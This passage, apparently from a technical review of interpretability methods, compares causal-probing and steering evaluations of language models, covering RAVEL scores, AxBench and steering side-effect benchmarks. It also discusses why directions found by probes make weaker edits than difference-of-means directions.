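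| Sparse autoencoder | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 | 36.8 |
| RLAP | 46.2 | 51.6 | 48.9 | 48.8 |
| DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 60.3 |
| MDAS | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 | 69.8 |

The autoencoder has a higher disentangle score than RLAP on RAVEL, where that score is the average of the cause and isolate scores, but a much lower harmonic mean. An edit that did nothing would get about the same disentangle score as RLAP. Llama 2 answers 97.1% of the city prompts correctly, so the edit's isolate score would be about 97% and its disentangle score about 49%. The separate cause and isolate scores are more informative than their average.

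Even those scores depend on settings that Huang and colleagues chose to maximise the average. On continents, RLAP had an isolate score of 89.4% but a cause score of only 21.0%, although a linear probe on an earlier layer identified the continents of new cities with 96% accuracy. MDAS changed the continent 69.2% of the time, with an isolate score of 92.1%. The model was therefore using information about continents at that position, and RLAP mostly failed to change it.

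The trade-off seen in the probe scores also appears here. Replacing a larger part of the embedding generally raises cause and lowers isolate. Some pairs of attributes, such as country and language, remained hard to separate with all five supervised methods, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence about how the model stores them. A correct change can also lower the isolate score. Moving Paris to Japan should also move it to Asia, but the benchmark counts the change of continent as a failure of isolation.

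### What output-based measures need and miss

| Measure | Requirements | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness and selectivity | Labels and a validation probe for each property | Edits that affect the probe but not the model, and damage to properties without a probe |
| Fall in accuracy | A task whose answer should depend on the property | Weakened preferences, and the reason for a fall |
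| Controls of Elazar and colleagues | Labels, random edits and some retraining | Lost information that the retrained part can do without |
| RAVEL | Prompts that make the model state each attribute correctly | Encodings that don't affect those answers |

Output-based measures avoid the uncertainty about validation probes, but their null results are ambiguous. A low cause score may mean that the edit failed or that the model doesn't use the encoding. A high completeness score would favour the second explanation, if the probe is trustworthy.

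When an edit fails to change the model's answer, a successful edit by another method can show that the model does use the property. Once MDAS has changed the answer about a city's continent by editing a particular embedding, RLAP's failure at the same position can't mean that the model ignores continents there. This works only for properties that some method can control, so it would be of little use for phrase boundaries if no edit to them had a noticeable effect.

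Like HDMI, the method from *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, DAS searches for edits that produce the desired answer. Its edits are trained on the model's output, so a high cause score is partly a result of that training. Testing on new entities and wordings guards against memorised solutions, but the search may still find an edit that forces the answer through a mechanism the unedited model never uses.

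### Probe directions in steering benchmarks

Steering means editing a model's embeddings to make its text express a chosen concept. The aim is control, so a steering vector can succeed without revealing how the model normally works. Steering benchmarks are still relevant because they measure intended effects and side effects separately, and some include directions taken from probes.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts in *AxBench* at each of four sites in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. One of their methods trains a linear probe to detect a concept, scales its weight vector to length 1, and adds a multiple of that vector to the embeddings. Another language model rates each response from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses the concept, how relevant it is to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so fluent text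 without the concept scores 0. Wu and colleagues choose the multiple using half of the instructions and report results on the other half. Canby and colleagues appear not to have taken this precaution.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods, again including a linear probe, on the same two Gemma models. It keeps the concept rating separate from eleven measures of side effects, covering fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, refusals and other behaviour. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. No method that edits embeddings expressed the concept better than a written prompt without also having worse side effects on average.

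The probe direction seems to have done poorly. Yang and colleagues compare methods across languages on the smaller model, leaving out any that improved the overall score by less than 0.1 on English prompts. The linear probe is not among the 13 methods that remain, so its gain was presumably below 0.1. The remaining methods do include the difference between the average embeddings with and without the concept, which is even simpler to compute.

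Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved abilities unrelated to the concept. Reversing the direction removed or reversed these gains, which suggests a link between the concept and the ability rather than a general effect of small disturbances. Their composite score counts an improvement as negative damage, so a gain in one ability can offset harm to another. For causal probing, an improvement would be as much of a problem as a loss, because the edit still changes something other than its target.

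Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, offer an explanation for why a good probe can make a poor edit. They compare a range of directions. One end of the range is the difference between the two classes' average embeddings, and the other is a direction that gives less weight to features that vary a lot within each class, because those features are less useful for telling the classes apart.

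Suppose, as a made-up example, that each embedding has two coordinates. The average singular embedding exceeds the average plural one by (1, 1), and the coordinates vary independently within each class, with variances 4 and 1. Dividing each difference by its variance gives the weights of the best linear probe, (0.25, 1). Adding (1, 1) to a typical plural embedding makes it a typical singular one and raises the probe's score by 1.25. Adding about (0.29, 1.18), which points along the probe's weights, raises the score by the same amount, so both edits count as equally successful when judged by the probe. But the second edit changes the first coordinate by less than a third of what it should, so it would barely affect a model that relied on that coordinate.

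RLACE and INLP differ in a similar way, since the direction that best predicts a property is generally not the one whose removal best hides it. Sadeghi and Becker tested whether this distinction matters for truthfulness and sentiment in three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the difference in averages than the best probing directions were. They computed the directions from a formula, so the result may not hold exactly for trained probes.

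Sadeghi and Becker also choose the strength differently. For each model and concept, they adjust the strength of every direction until each changes the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and then compare the intended effects. This requires no labels for non-target properties, though they note that directions that disturb neutral text equally may not disturb the task itself equally. A causal probing study could similarly compare the completeness of different methods at a fixed selectivity, such as 0.9, instead of at each method's most reliable setting.

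The same finding suggests an experiment on AlterRep, which moves embeddings along its probes' weights and scores badly on the larger Pythia models. Replacing those weights with the difference between the average singular and plural embeddings would test whether the choice of direction causes the low scores. If completeness, selectivity and the effect on the verb all improved, the low scores would reflect INLP's classifiers more than how Pythia encodes number.
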